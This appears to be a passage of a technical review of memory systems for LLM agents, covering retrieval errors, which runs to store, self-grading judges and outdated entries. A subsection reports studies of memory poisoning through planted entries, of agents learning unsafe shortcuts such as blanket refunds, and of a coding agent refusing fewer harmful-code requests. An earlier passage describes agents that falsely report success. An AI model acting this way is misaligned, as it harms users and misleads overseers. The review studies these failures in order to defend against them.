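A third option is to let the agent do the searching. The agent in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) writes its own query, gets a list of matching episodes and chooses which to open. For example, if an action fails, it can look up what happened around that time. This keeps unneeded entries out of the prompt, but it fails if the agent doesn't recognise when to search.

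*Recall or Recheck?* (2026) measured how often that happens in phone tasks. A relatively weak agent, UI-Venus-2-9B, looked only at the phone's current contents in 22% of the tasks that depended on past information. It did the same in 27% of the tasks that needed both past and current information, and failed every one of these runs. Two stronger agents consulted both sources in 98% to 99% of such tasks. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), most production systems search once at the start and let the agent search again later.

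Loading the whole memory avoids missing an entry and works well enough for a short list, such as ExpeL's insights, but it becomes impractical as the store grows. Allard and colleagues' lessons average about 1,000 tokens each, so loading all 244 would add roughly 240,000 tokens to every turn. When they added lessons at random, success peaked at 40 to 60 lessons and then fell.

### Retrieval failures

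Retrieval can miss a useful entry that is in the store. In the *Hippo* replay, the five nearest entries included no match in 63 of the 363 cases where one existed, or 17%. Re-ranking could not have helped in those cases, because the model chose only from those five. A longer shortlist would recover some of the missing entries, but the model would have to process more text.

The opposite failure is to retrieve an entry that looks similar but doesn't apply. A plain search for the nearest entries always returns something, even if the store holds nothing relevant. An entry can also describe the right procedure but contain the wrong details. Li and colleagues measured this by giving the agent the full text of an old run. When the new task differed greatly from the old one, for example in four or more details, in 46.9% of cases the agent repeated an old value that conflicted with the new task.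 It might send a file to the previous recipient. An outdated entry can cause the same kind of error.

Near-duplicates can crowd out more varied entries. If the booking agent has reserved the same Leeds room thirty times, the five nearest entries may all describe the same uneventful booking, which would keep a run in which the room was already taken out of the prompt. The system in *MemHarness* (2026) can skip a new entry if its cosine similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.85, and it removes near-duplicates again at retrieval. The game-playing agent mentioned earlier retrieves eight cases and reserves about half of the places for good outcomes and half for bad ones.

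The evidence on near-duplicates is indirect. *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents* (2026) compared ways of choosing ten past runs for agents that operate websites. The best mixture, the five nearest runs plus five linked to them in a graph, did better than the ten nearest. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) grouped similar entries to shrink the store. Agents did best with a store of intermediate size, although the full store supplied entries that were more similar to the task. Both results suggest that variety helps, but neither experiment measured the harm from duplicates separately.

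Finally, a system can retrieve too many entries. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues measured success rates of 39.0% without memory and 49.7% with lessons from one past task. The rate fell to 46.0% with lessons from two tasks, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. They suggest that the extra lessons introduced conflicts or noise.

The best number was different in other tests. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) reports that success on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, rose as the number of entries increased from one to five and then levelled off. With a single search per task, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues found that retrieving four past runs instead of one raised success on ALFWorld from 39.3% to 64.2%. On the harder ScienceWorld tasks, with a store of similarly hard runs, success fell from 18.0% with one run to 15.4% with two and 13.0% with four. The best number seems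 to depend on the entries' relevance and length and on how well the model handles long prompts, so developers have to find it by testing on their own tasks.

### Adapting an old run to a new task

An agent can still use a past run whose details don't fit the new task if the procedure is separated from those details. Li and colleagues have a model read the retrieved run, the new task and the first observation, then write a short note. The note contains the procedure to follow, the details to look up again, the conditions for using the advice and a final check. For a new purchase based on the kettle run, the note might include checking for a payment method, looking up this customer's card and address, and confirming that the order went through.

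The agent completed 62.3% of tasks with such notes, 51.6% with the full run, 47.9% with a summary written before the new task was known, and 38.4% without memory. When the tasks differed greatly, the notes reduced the share of cases in which the agent wrongly repeated a value from 46.9% to 10.9%. The notes also used about half as many tokens as the full runs, including the tokens used to write them.

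Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bifrost*, adapt past runs inside the model instead. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states. Bifrost averages the hidden states for a set of old runs and subtracts this average from the hidden state for the new task. It then adds a multiple of the difference to the model's hidden state as the model answers:

Δ = h(new task) − average of h(old runs)

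h′ = h + αΔ

The number α sets the strength of the shift. For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the old runs average (2, 1), and the new task gives (3, 3). Then Δ = (1, 2), and with α = 1 a hidden state of (2.5, 1.5) becomes (3.5, 3.5). The shift changes neither the text of the old runs in the prompt nor the model's weights.

Tran and colleagues tested Bifrost on three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model its successful answers from one set of problems while it worked on another. Answers to algebra questions (AQUA) were used for school maths (GSM8K), elementary science (ARC-Easy) for graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), and one set of programming problems (HumanEval) for another (LiveCodeBench). The table gives the percentage of new problems the 8-billion-parameter model solved, on the first attempt for programming.

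| New problems | No past answers | Past answers in the prompt | Bifrost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 80.8 | 90.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 17.7 | 22.2 | 37.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.9 | 12.8 | 17.8 |

Part of the improvement may have little to do with experience. Each GPQA-Diamond question has four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model scored below that in both of the table's conditions without Bifrost. With Bifrost, the smallest model scored 44.4%, more than the largest. The shift may therefore have helped the models give answers in the expected form. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing the past answers from the prompt lowered the score only from 85.0% to 84.3%, while a shift in a random direction lowered it to 78.0%. The shift therefore accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

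The problems were also single questions rather than tasks with many actions, so it is unclear whether Bifrost would help an agent that books rooms or shops online. Developers can use it only if they can read and change the model's hidden states, which excludes models that run only on another company's servers.

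## Which runs are kept, and how errors spread

An agent can retrieve only what its memory contains, so its later work depends on which runs the system kept. The easiest policy is to keep every run, and the usual alternative is to discard runs that an evaluator rejects.

### Four admission policies

Xiong and colleagues tested four policies on three agents that do very different work:

- The health-records agent answers clinicians' questions about MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, by writing code that searches them. It attempted 2,392 questions.
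- The driving agent plans a car's route for the next three seconds. It attempted 2,000 traffic scenes, and a run succeeded if the planned route stayed close enough to the correct one on average.
- The intrusion agent reads measurements of network traffic and picks one of 34 labels, which cover many kinds of attack as well as harmless traffic. It attempted 1,200 cases.

With fixed memory, the store held only its initial entries. The other policies added every run, only the runs that a language model approved, or only the runs that matched the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the final number of entries in brackets.

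| Policy | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| Language-model filter | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Ground-truth filter | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

Storing everything gave the lowest score for all three agents, and the ground-truth filter gave the highest. The differences on intrusion detection were small. Fixed memory beat storing everything by three cases out of 1,200, and the ground-truth filter beat fixed memory by 37 cases.

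On health records, the "language-model filter" was only the agent's own signal that it had finished. The system added 1,781 runs to memory, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so well over half of the new entries must have been wrong. Accuracy was still nearly double that with a fixed memory. Perhaps the agent can learn how to search the records from a program that runs to the end, even if its answer is wrong, while an unfinished attempt is a bad example of both searching and answering.

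The driving results show how much the choice of runs matters. The language-model filter and the ground-truth filter added nearly the same number of runs (981 and 998), but the agent's success rate was 37% with the first and 51% with the second. With the language-model filter, the agent did worse than with just the 180 entries it started with. The language model's lenient instructions let a route pass if it led generally towards the goal, stayed on the drivable area and avoided collisions. Many routes that meet those conditions are still far from the correct one.

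The ground-truth filter is an oracle, meaning it uses answers that an agent in real use wouldn't have. Xiong and colleagues call it human evaluation, but they simulated the human by comparing each output with the correct answer. Its scores therefore show what a very good evaluator could achieve.

Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. On the driving tasks, Xiong and colleagues also compared fixed memory with the ground-truth filter using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and saw the same trend. The evidence for newer models is less direct. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. One of its designs stores every run, successful or not, with its outcome. After 500 practice runs per environment, agents with this store completed an average of 53.5% of held-out tasks, against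 40.6% for agents without memory, and did better in all nine combinations of model and environment.

So an unfiltered store can be better than none. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Xiong and colleagues compared their unfiltered store with a small store of correct runs. Wang and colleagues did not compare theirs with any store limited to successful runs.

### Measuring experience-following

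Xiong and colleagues attribute their results to experience-following, the agents' tendency to imitate the entries they retrieve. To measure it, they scored each run on input similarity, which compares the new task with the retrieved one, and output similarity, which compares the agent's actions with the contents of the entry.

The calculation depends on the agent. On health records, input similarity is the highest cosine similarity between the new question and a retrieved one. For output similarity, a plagiarism detector compares the new program with the program from that closest entry. For intrusion detection, the researchers compared the traffic measurements one by one and used embeddings for the answers. For driving, output similarity is

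exp(−|v1 − v2|²),

where v1 and v2 are two routes written as lists of coordinates. Identical routes score 1, routes at a distance of 1 score 0.37, and routes at a distance of 2 score 0.02. The main text describes these as the new route and the retrieved one. The appendix instead describes the comparison as one with the correct route, which would measure accuracy and not following.

As the stores grew, the agents found closer matches for each new task, and average input and output similarity rose together. With fixed memory on the driving tasks, both stayed low. Experience-following would produce this pattern, but the pattern is fairly weak evidence of copying. Xiong and colleagues plotted running averages, and two running averages that both rise over time will correlate whether or not one affects the other. Similar tasks also tend to have similar correct answers, so an agent could produce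 a similar output without using the stored entry.

Robots offer a more direct test, because software can check whether a movement repeats stored coordinates. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) examined 510 test episodes, of which 93 failed. In 41 of the failures, at least a quarter of the points on the robot's path lay within a centimetre of a stored coordinate. On a nut-tightening task, more than half of the points were that close in all six failures and all 14 successes. The robot seems to have followed its memory equally closely whether or not the stored movement suited the situation.

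### How errors spread

If an agent follows a bad entry, its run may go wrong in the same way. If the system then stores that run, there are two bad entries for later tasks to retrieve. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

To measure the damage, the researchers ran a second version of each driving policy. The agent retrieved the same past tasks, but with the correct routes in place of the stored ones. The examples differed only in their routes, so the gap between the two versions' results shows how much harm the errors in the entries did.

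Under every policy, the agent immediately fell behind its error-free version. The gap widened over time when the store admitted everything or used the language-model filter. With the ground-truth filter, the agent gradually caught up and slightly overtook the error-free version after about 2,000 runs, which surprised Xiong and colleagues. One possible reason is that a model can imitate its own successful routes more easily than the recorded ones.

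Once the stored routes were correct, keeping every run worked about as well as filtering them with a language model. This suggests that errors in the entries caused most of the harm and the number of entries caused little. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the initial entries and stored nothing new. The driving agent's success rate still fell quickly within 500 runs, so bad entries can do damage even when the agent's later errors are never stored.

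Errors can also spread through lessons. If the booking agent's memory contains the false lesson that the Leeds office accepts bookings only before noon, an agent that reads it will turn down afternoon requests. Those runs will contain no afternoon bookings, so a model that later reviews them may write the same lesson again in new words. Deleting the original lesson would not remove these runs or the new lesson. Wang and colleagues call this process error reproduction.

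They tested a remedy in which the system stores only runs and their outcomes. For each new task, the system either shows the agent some old runs directly or has a model write advice from them and then discards the advice. It chooses between these options using a score based on results from similar tasks. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks completed with this design and with a version that also stored the advice for later tasks.

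| Model and environment | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding the advice was better every time, and much better for the weaker model. Averaged over all nine combinations, agents that discarded advice completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents with stores of runs alone, 49.0% for those with stores of lessons alone, and 49.3% for those with both.

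These results show that storing advice hurt, but not that reproduced errors were the cause. Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction by tracing which lessons had been in the prompt during the runs behind each new lesson. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from runs with flagged lessons in the prompt. In one setting the gap was 55 points. Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, though, because the agent would tend to retrieve the same lessons for them and fail for other reasons. The researchers also don't report how many lessons were in each group.

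### A simple model of the feedback

A small calculation shows how the filter affects the store in the long run. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the agent retrieves one entry for each task and that every entry is either good or bad. A run succeeds with probability 0.8 after a good entry and 0.2 after a bad one. If g is the share of good entries in the store, the success rate is

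s = 0.8g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.2 + 0.6g.

If the system stores every run, the share of new entries that are good equals the success rate s. The store's mix stops changing when this share equals g, the share of good entries already in the store, so g = 0.2 + 0.6g. Both g and the success rate are then 0.5. A store that starts with only good entries will drift down to the same level, because 20% of the new runs fail at first, and storing those failures makes later runs more likely to fail.

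Now suppose a filter admits 90% of good runs and 30% of bad ones. The share of good runs among new entries is

0.9s / (0.9s + 0.3(1 − s)).

Setting this equal to g and replacing s with 0.2 + 0.6g gives 6g² − 2g − 3 = 0. The positive solution is g ≈ 0.89, so the success rate is about 0.74. A perfect filter would give 0.8, so this one achieves most of the possible gain.

The final mix depends only on the ratio of the two admission rates. A stricter filter that admitted 30% of good runs and 10% of bad ones would lead to the same success rate, though the store would grow more slowly.

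The model leaves out the main reason to let a store grow: a larger store offers closer matches. In the model, a fixed store of good entries would give a success rate of 0.8 forever, and no growing store could beat it. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the ground-truth filter beat fixed memory on all three kinds of task, probably because the agents could retrieve runs that were more similar to the current task. A growing store also brings more errors, and on the driving tasks, the errors that the language-model filter let through seem to have outweighed the benefit of closer matches.

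Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) used a similar model with measured values in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. They tested an agent that answers questions by writing database queries, using BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about real databases. The agent stores every run, grades it without seeing the correct answer, and later retrieves runs together with their grades. A wrong grade therefore makes a bad entry look trustworthy, but doesn't change which entries the agent sees.

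The agent marked 90% of its correct runs as correct, but also 76% of its wrong ones. Its error rate was 32% when none of the four retrieved runs was a wrong run marked as correct, and 61% when all four were. From these measurements, the model predicts that 45% of the entries marked as correct will eventually be wrong, close to the observed 42%. A calculation that ignores the effect of retrieved wrong runs on later errors gives 28%.

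The close match is weaker evidence for a feedback loop than it appears. The agent got about 46% of all questions wrong. Given the two admission rates, that error rate implies that 42% of admitted entries would be wrong, whatever caused the errors. The case for feedback depends on whether bad entries caused the rise in the error rate from 32% to 61%. Asadolahi and colleagues found a similar rise among simple, moderate and challenging questions, so differences between these difficulty levels don't explain it. But a confusing database could still produce both wrong entries and wrong answers to similar questions.

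The measured admission rates are also much worse than those in the made-up example. A filter that admitted 90% of good runs and 76% of bad ones would raise the example's success rate only from 0.50 to about 0.56.

### Where the verdict comes from

The best way to judge a run is to test its result directly, but many tasks have no such test when the run ends. Developers then often ask a language model to judge the run, usually the same model that did the task.

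Models often mark their own wrong answers as correct. Asadolahi and colleagues had three models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers without seeing the solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The setups differed slightly, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. Such errors matter most when tasks are hard, because wrong runs then outnumber correct ones. In one set of 300 answers, Haiku marked 144 of its answers as correct, but only 15 of those 144 were correct.

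A different model is not necessarily a better judge. When GPT-5.4 re-graded Haiku's answers, the correlation between the stored grades and the truth rose only from 0.22 to 0.32. Averaging the verdicts of three GPT-5.4 models gave 0.27. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The judges tended to make the same mistakes as Haiku, so combining them didn't cancel out the errors. An evaluator that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

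However, models do not always favour their own family. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how often judges accepted failed runs on phone tasks. GPT-5-mini accepted 23.3% of failures by agents from its own family and 8.7% of failures by others. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did the reverse, accepting 13.4% of failures from its own family and 31.7% from others. Some agents' failures may be harder to spot, so the study also compared each judge with other judges. After this adjustment, GPT-5-mini's preference for its own family was no longer clear across all six judging methods combined, but it remained with the simplest method.

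The judges' mistakes on those phone tasks were often ones a person might make when looking quickly. Some judges accepted a final screen that only resembled the right one. Others missed an unfinished part of the task or a condition such as "cheapest" or a particular date.

The hardest failures to detect are runs where the agent reports success without finishing the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell such runs from real successes in simulated customer-service tasks. Its score is 1 if the judge always ranks a real success above a false one, and 0.5 if the judge guesses. None of the five judges scored above 0.65, even with the complete correct specification of the task. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of commands, GPT-4o reached 0.54 at best. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

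Simple checks on what actually happened can help more than another opinion. In the database experiment, Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the grade of a stored run in any of these cases:

- The query crashed, took too long, or gave different results when repeated.
- The query returned nothing although the question called for an answer.
- The query searched for a name or other value that didn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from an old run.

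The checks missed many wrong runs, but about 90% of the runs they flagged were wrong. The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory, and 56.9% with the checks added. The checks raised accuracy in both task orders tested, by 1.9 and 3.9 percentage points.

A system can also judge an entry by the results of later tasks that use it. If agents keep failing after they retrieve a certain run, that run is probably a bad example, even if it passed at first. Xiong and colleagues call these later results "free quality labels" in the 2026 version of their study, because the system evaluates each new task anyway. Sarukkai and colleagues use the same idea to score stored runs. But the labels are only as accurate as the evaluator, and they arrive after the entry has had a chance to do harm.

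Even a correct verdict doesn't show which actions mattered. In one robot task in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, the robot had to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven practice successes, the environment registered success only while the robot was adjusting a pen that already seemed to be in place. The memory then included advice to make such late adjustments, along with a note that their effect was unclear. The robot succeeded in only 5 of 20 test episodes.

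In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often memory entries mislead an agent. They collected 355 failures by an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-flash, all with memory and on tasks it had solved three times out of three without it. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each failed run with a successful one and traced 52% of the failures to an entry the agent had followed. The entry itself was wrong in 20% of all failures. For example, according to one lesson, an ALFWorld task was complete once an object lay next to a lit lamp, but the run that produced the lesson contradicted this. In other cases, the entry was valid but didn't apply to the task, or the agent misused it.

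Their remedy is to link each lesson to the run that produced it. The agent can open that run when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. With lessons alone, the average score over eight test suites rose from 79.5 to 87.0, and with the links it reached 90.2. Of the tasks the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% when it had only the lessons and 4.5% when it also had the links. It failed 9.7% of them when rerun without memory, so some of these failures are due to chance.

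### Whether to keep failed runs

An admission filter normally drops failed runs, which can contain useful information. A run that failed because a date field rejected typed text would help the next agent if that agent read it as a warning. Keeping the run is risky because of experience-following. A model whose prompt contains a long record of an earlier agent typing dates into the field may well do the same.

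Whether failures help seems to depend on the form of the entry. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) compared memories built from successes, failures and both. Successes alone gave the best results for shortened trajectories on both models tested, while failures alone were best for general principles on DeepSeek-V3.2. This fits Ouyang and colleagues' results on shopping tasks, where failures noticeably improved lessons but barely improved raw trajectories. An agent can learn what to avoid from a lesson, whereas a raw record mainly gives it a sequence of actions to imitate.

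Lee and colleagues also found lessons from failures useful. In ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, lessons from failures alone worked better than lessons from successes alone, and combining the two worked best. But lessons from failures also caused the most new mistakes. With these lessons and no links to the original runs, the agent failed 9.3% of the PlanCraft tasks and 9.4% of the ScienceWorld tasks that it usually solved without memory. Adding the links lowered the rate to 7.1% on PlanCraft but only to 8.9% on ScienceWorld.

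A model has to guess why a run failed, and a wrong guess can lead it to reject a method that works. In one PlanCraft case, the lesson drawn from a failed run was to avoid a valid crafting procedure, while the lesson from a successful run was to use it. An agent that had only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed. An agent that could open the original runs saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task.

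Successes and failures may also help in different ways. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a task that required ten pieces of evidence on several topics. Without memory, the agent made one general search and chose tools that covered only 20% of what it needed. Lessons from failures led it to split the request into parts, and coverage rose to 80% over ten turns. Lessons from successes gave the same coverage in five turns. With both, the agent also finished in five turns, and none of its tool calls failed. This is a single example, but the study similarly recommends successes alone to use fewer resources, and both together for better coverage and performance.

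Testing entries before storing them may matter more than choosing between successes and failures. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) tested a system on ALFWorld that keeps both corrections from failures and memories of what worked, and puts each entry through two tests before storing it. The agent, based on Qwen3.5-27B, completed 61.2% of tasks without memory and 96.3% with the full system. It completed 86.8% without the corrections and 83.8% without the memories of what worked. Removing both tests lowered the result to 73.4%, a larger drop than removing either kind of entry.

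### Unsafe shortcuts and planted entries

A filter that checks only the outcome will keep runs that got good results in a bad way. A customer-service agent might earn five-star ratings by refunding everyone who complains. The ratings are real, so the filter keeps these runs, and later agents learn from them that refunds please customers.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied how agents can become less safe as they learn from their own work, which they call misevolution. For one test, they wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case paired a history of past actions and feedback with a new request for which the kind of action rated best in the history was harmful or against the company's interests. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and the agent advised a person with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.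 Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the unsafe action in more than 60% of cases. None of the models tested did so without the histories.

The researchers designed these histories to be misleading, so the figure doesn't measure how often a real store would become unsafe. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60 and then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and one such entry in its memory may have been enough to cause the change.

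Unsafe behaviour can also emerge when the stored work is harmless. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B practise on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. The researchers didn't test a prompt with other coding advice of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the experience itself. An outcome filter would not have helped, because the strategies came from legitimate work.

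A simple defence is to tell the agent that its memories are "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and lowered the average rate of unsafe choices in the 40 written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Neither improvement restored the behaviour the models had without memory.

Another option is to have a second evaluator check each run for safety before it is stored, though this might reject many harmless runs. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 3.5's safety judgments with a human reviewer's on replies by agents in settings such as a medical practice and a university registrar's office. The model caught at least 95% of the unsafe replies, but only 50% to 69% of the replies it flagged were unsafe. These false alarms may be acceptable for an experience memory, since losing a good entry usually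 does less harm than keeping a dangerous one.

An outsider may also plant an entry. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites several studies of such attacks and of defences against them. A planted entry can pass an outcome filter if it looks like the record of a successful run, and experience-following then makes agents likely to imitate it. The cases written by Shao and colleagues give some idea of the possible effect, because the agent had not produced those entries itself either. The models went from making no unsafe choices to making them in most cases, and the warning in the prompt removed less than a third of these choices.

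An evaluator that sees only the text of a run is unlikely to detect a convincing forgery, so the system also needs other safeguards. It can accept entries only from runs it carried out itself and keep different customers' entries apart. It can also record each entry's source and which entries were in the prompt during each run. An operator who discovers a planted entry can then find the later runs that may have followed it and remove those as well.

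## Entries that go out of date

An entry can be correct when the system stores it but mislead an agent months later because the website, tool or rule it describes has changed. An admission filter can't prevent this, since the stored run succeeded.

### How a correct entry becomes wrong

Entries often go out of date because an interface changes. *EvoArena* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that work at the command line, reproduces such changes by moving files, changing commands and upgrading software packages. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. An update to an API can invalidate every stored call to it, and few memory systems track versions.

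A rule can also change while the screen stays the same. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) includes a test in which an agent had to buy something in a "warm color", which at first meant yellow and later red. An agent based on GPT-4o with records of its earlier purchases scored 100 before the switch and 75 after it. Without memory, it scored 87.5 after the switch.

If a firm replaces a tool but the old one still runs, an agent that keeps using the old one may not get an error. For example, a booking agent could reserve rooms through last year's system, and nobody would hold them.

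Finally, an entry can go out of date because the model changes, even if the environment stays the same. A reminder to double-check the year in every date may help a weak model but only take up space in a stronger model's prompt. The evidence that stronger models need such advice less is mixed. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) gave stored skills to models that had not helped produce them. On τ²-Retail, a simulation of customer service for a shop, the smallest model gained 13.4 percentage points and three larger ones gained nothing measurable. On SkillFlow, another set of tasks, the smallest model gained nothing and the two largest open-weight models gained 16.6 and 13.5 points. The study's explanation is that the SkillFlow skills contained procedures, which help any model capable of carrying them out.

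When developers replace the encoder, they have to recompute the stored vectors, because the old and new encoders' vectors aren't comparable. According to *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), production systems can already do this, but developers lack measurements of how well different memory designs keep working after an upgrade.

### Why similarity search doesn't notice

Suppose the firm with the awkward booking form replaces it on 1 June with one that opens with a floor plan and has no pop-up calendar. The next day, an employee asks for a room for six in Leeds on Thursday. The store holds a run from March whose request was almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Neither request mentions the form, so the similarity would have been the same on 31 May, when the March run was still correct.

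New runs don't solve the problem immediately. A few weeks later, the store might hold two runs on the new form and thirty on the old one, so if the agent retrieves two entries, both may well describe the old form.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a search returns an outdated fact instead of the current one. The store held successive versions of 468 real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and each question asked for the current version. An embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

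### When an old entry is worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested whether stale entries can make an agent do worse than it would without memory. In their main test, the agent has to choose a tool that works for each task. Each sequence has four phases of 40 tasks. In the third phase, the tool that used to work stops working, and the agent is not told. A second version uses real software to process data files. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed during the third phase, averaged over 50 sequences.

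| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| Keep everything | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Overwrite with the latest success | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Clear the memory after a detected failure | 79.6 | 77.1 |
| TEPA | 95.0 | 95.0 |

With the simulated tools, an agent that kept every entry scored 21.0 for success, 32% lower than the 30.9 scored by an agent without memory.

Overwriting did no better because the system saved only successful choices. After the change, the agent followed the old entry and failed, so there was nothing new to save and the old entry stayed in place for the next task. Overwriting works much better when someone states the new value. On questions about facts updated this way, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89.0%, while keeping everything scored 58.3%.

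TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies the kind of task, and a value, which is the tool that worked. It counts the results that support the entry (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the entry's reliability as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The system retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. An entry with ten successes would need 25 failures to fall that far, so the system also retires any entry whose recent success rate is below 0.34, once at least three results are available. Retired entries move to an archive, where the agent doesn't retrieve them but a person can inspect them. If the old conditions return, new evidence can bring an entry back.

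Removing retirement cut TEPA's success rate in the third phase from 95.0% to 21.1%, so retirement was essential. It may not explain the whole result, because a control that wiped the memory at exactly the right moment reached only 81.2%. TEPA probably also found the new tool faster.

The main test also had no language model. A fixed program chose the tools, which isolates the effect of the memory, but a model might have read an error message and ignored the old entry. TEPA also had reliable keys in this test, and corrupting 20% of them reduced its success rate to 77.7%.

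In a third test, users' preferences changed. After those preferences fully reversed, an agent that kept every entry had a 13.8% success rate, compared with 83.7% for an agent without memory. A version of TEPA that also tries out new entries before using them averaged 91.0% over all phases. Retiring entries removed the harm, but the agent did no better than one without memory.

### When the current version is there too

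*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an old entry does damage when the agent also retrieves the new one, using 74 questions about invented facts. Each prompt contained four numbered statements and a note that higher numbers meant newer statements. In one condition, the prompt held the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, an outdated version of the current statement replaced one of the unrelated ones.

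Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly when the current statement appeared with only unrelated ones. When the outdated version was included, Qwen2.5-7B answered 44.6% correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 87.8% correctly. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated value.

The outdated values often matched common knowledge. For example, the older statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one named Thomas Kyd. The models may therefore have preferred what they learned in training, so the drop probably overstates the effect of an outdated statement alone. Both models are also small by current standards, and the larger one was much more robust.

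An entry can go out of date without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark implies that an earlier one no longer holds. In one, the user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The paper hides the two remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation and tests each model in three ways. The table gives the percentage of correct responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine language models tested without a separate memory system.

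| Type of request | Same subject (a new home in another city) | Different subject (a broken leg, so no cycling) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old information still holds | 92 | 69 |
| Takes the old information for granted | 30 | 14 |
| Mentions neither remark | 71 | 55 |

Gemini averaged 55.2% and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Gemini could usually recognise outdated information when asked about it directly. But when a request assumed the outdated information was still true, such as asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day", Gemini usually accepted the assumption.

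Memory systems had trouble even when they found both remarks. In LightMem, the best existing system in the test, the old remark was among the three entries closest to the new one in 60.5% of cases. The system flagged only 3.3% of these old remarks as needing an update.

### From facts to procedures

The experiments by Murshed, Poikarayil and colleagues, and Chao and colleagues all concern stored facts. The main TEPA test comes closer to testing a procedure, but each entry covers only the choice of one tool.

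These results apply only partly to stored runs. An agent that follows a stale procedure often sees an error, while one that repeats a stale fact may never find out it was wrong. But experience-following, the tendency to imitate retrieved runs, could make a past run harder for the agent to ignore than a single statement.

Yin and Du tested stored runs directly in WebShop, the imitation shopping site. After the "Buy Now" button, they added an advertising page where only one of several buttons completed the purchase. Once the agent had built its memory, they changed which button was correct, and later changed it again. The table gives the success rate over 20 attempts in each phase.

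| Memory | Original page | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Single steps from past runs | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| One complete successful run | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Single steps, with GLOVE | 85 | 85 | 95 |

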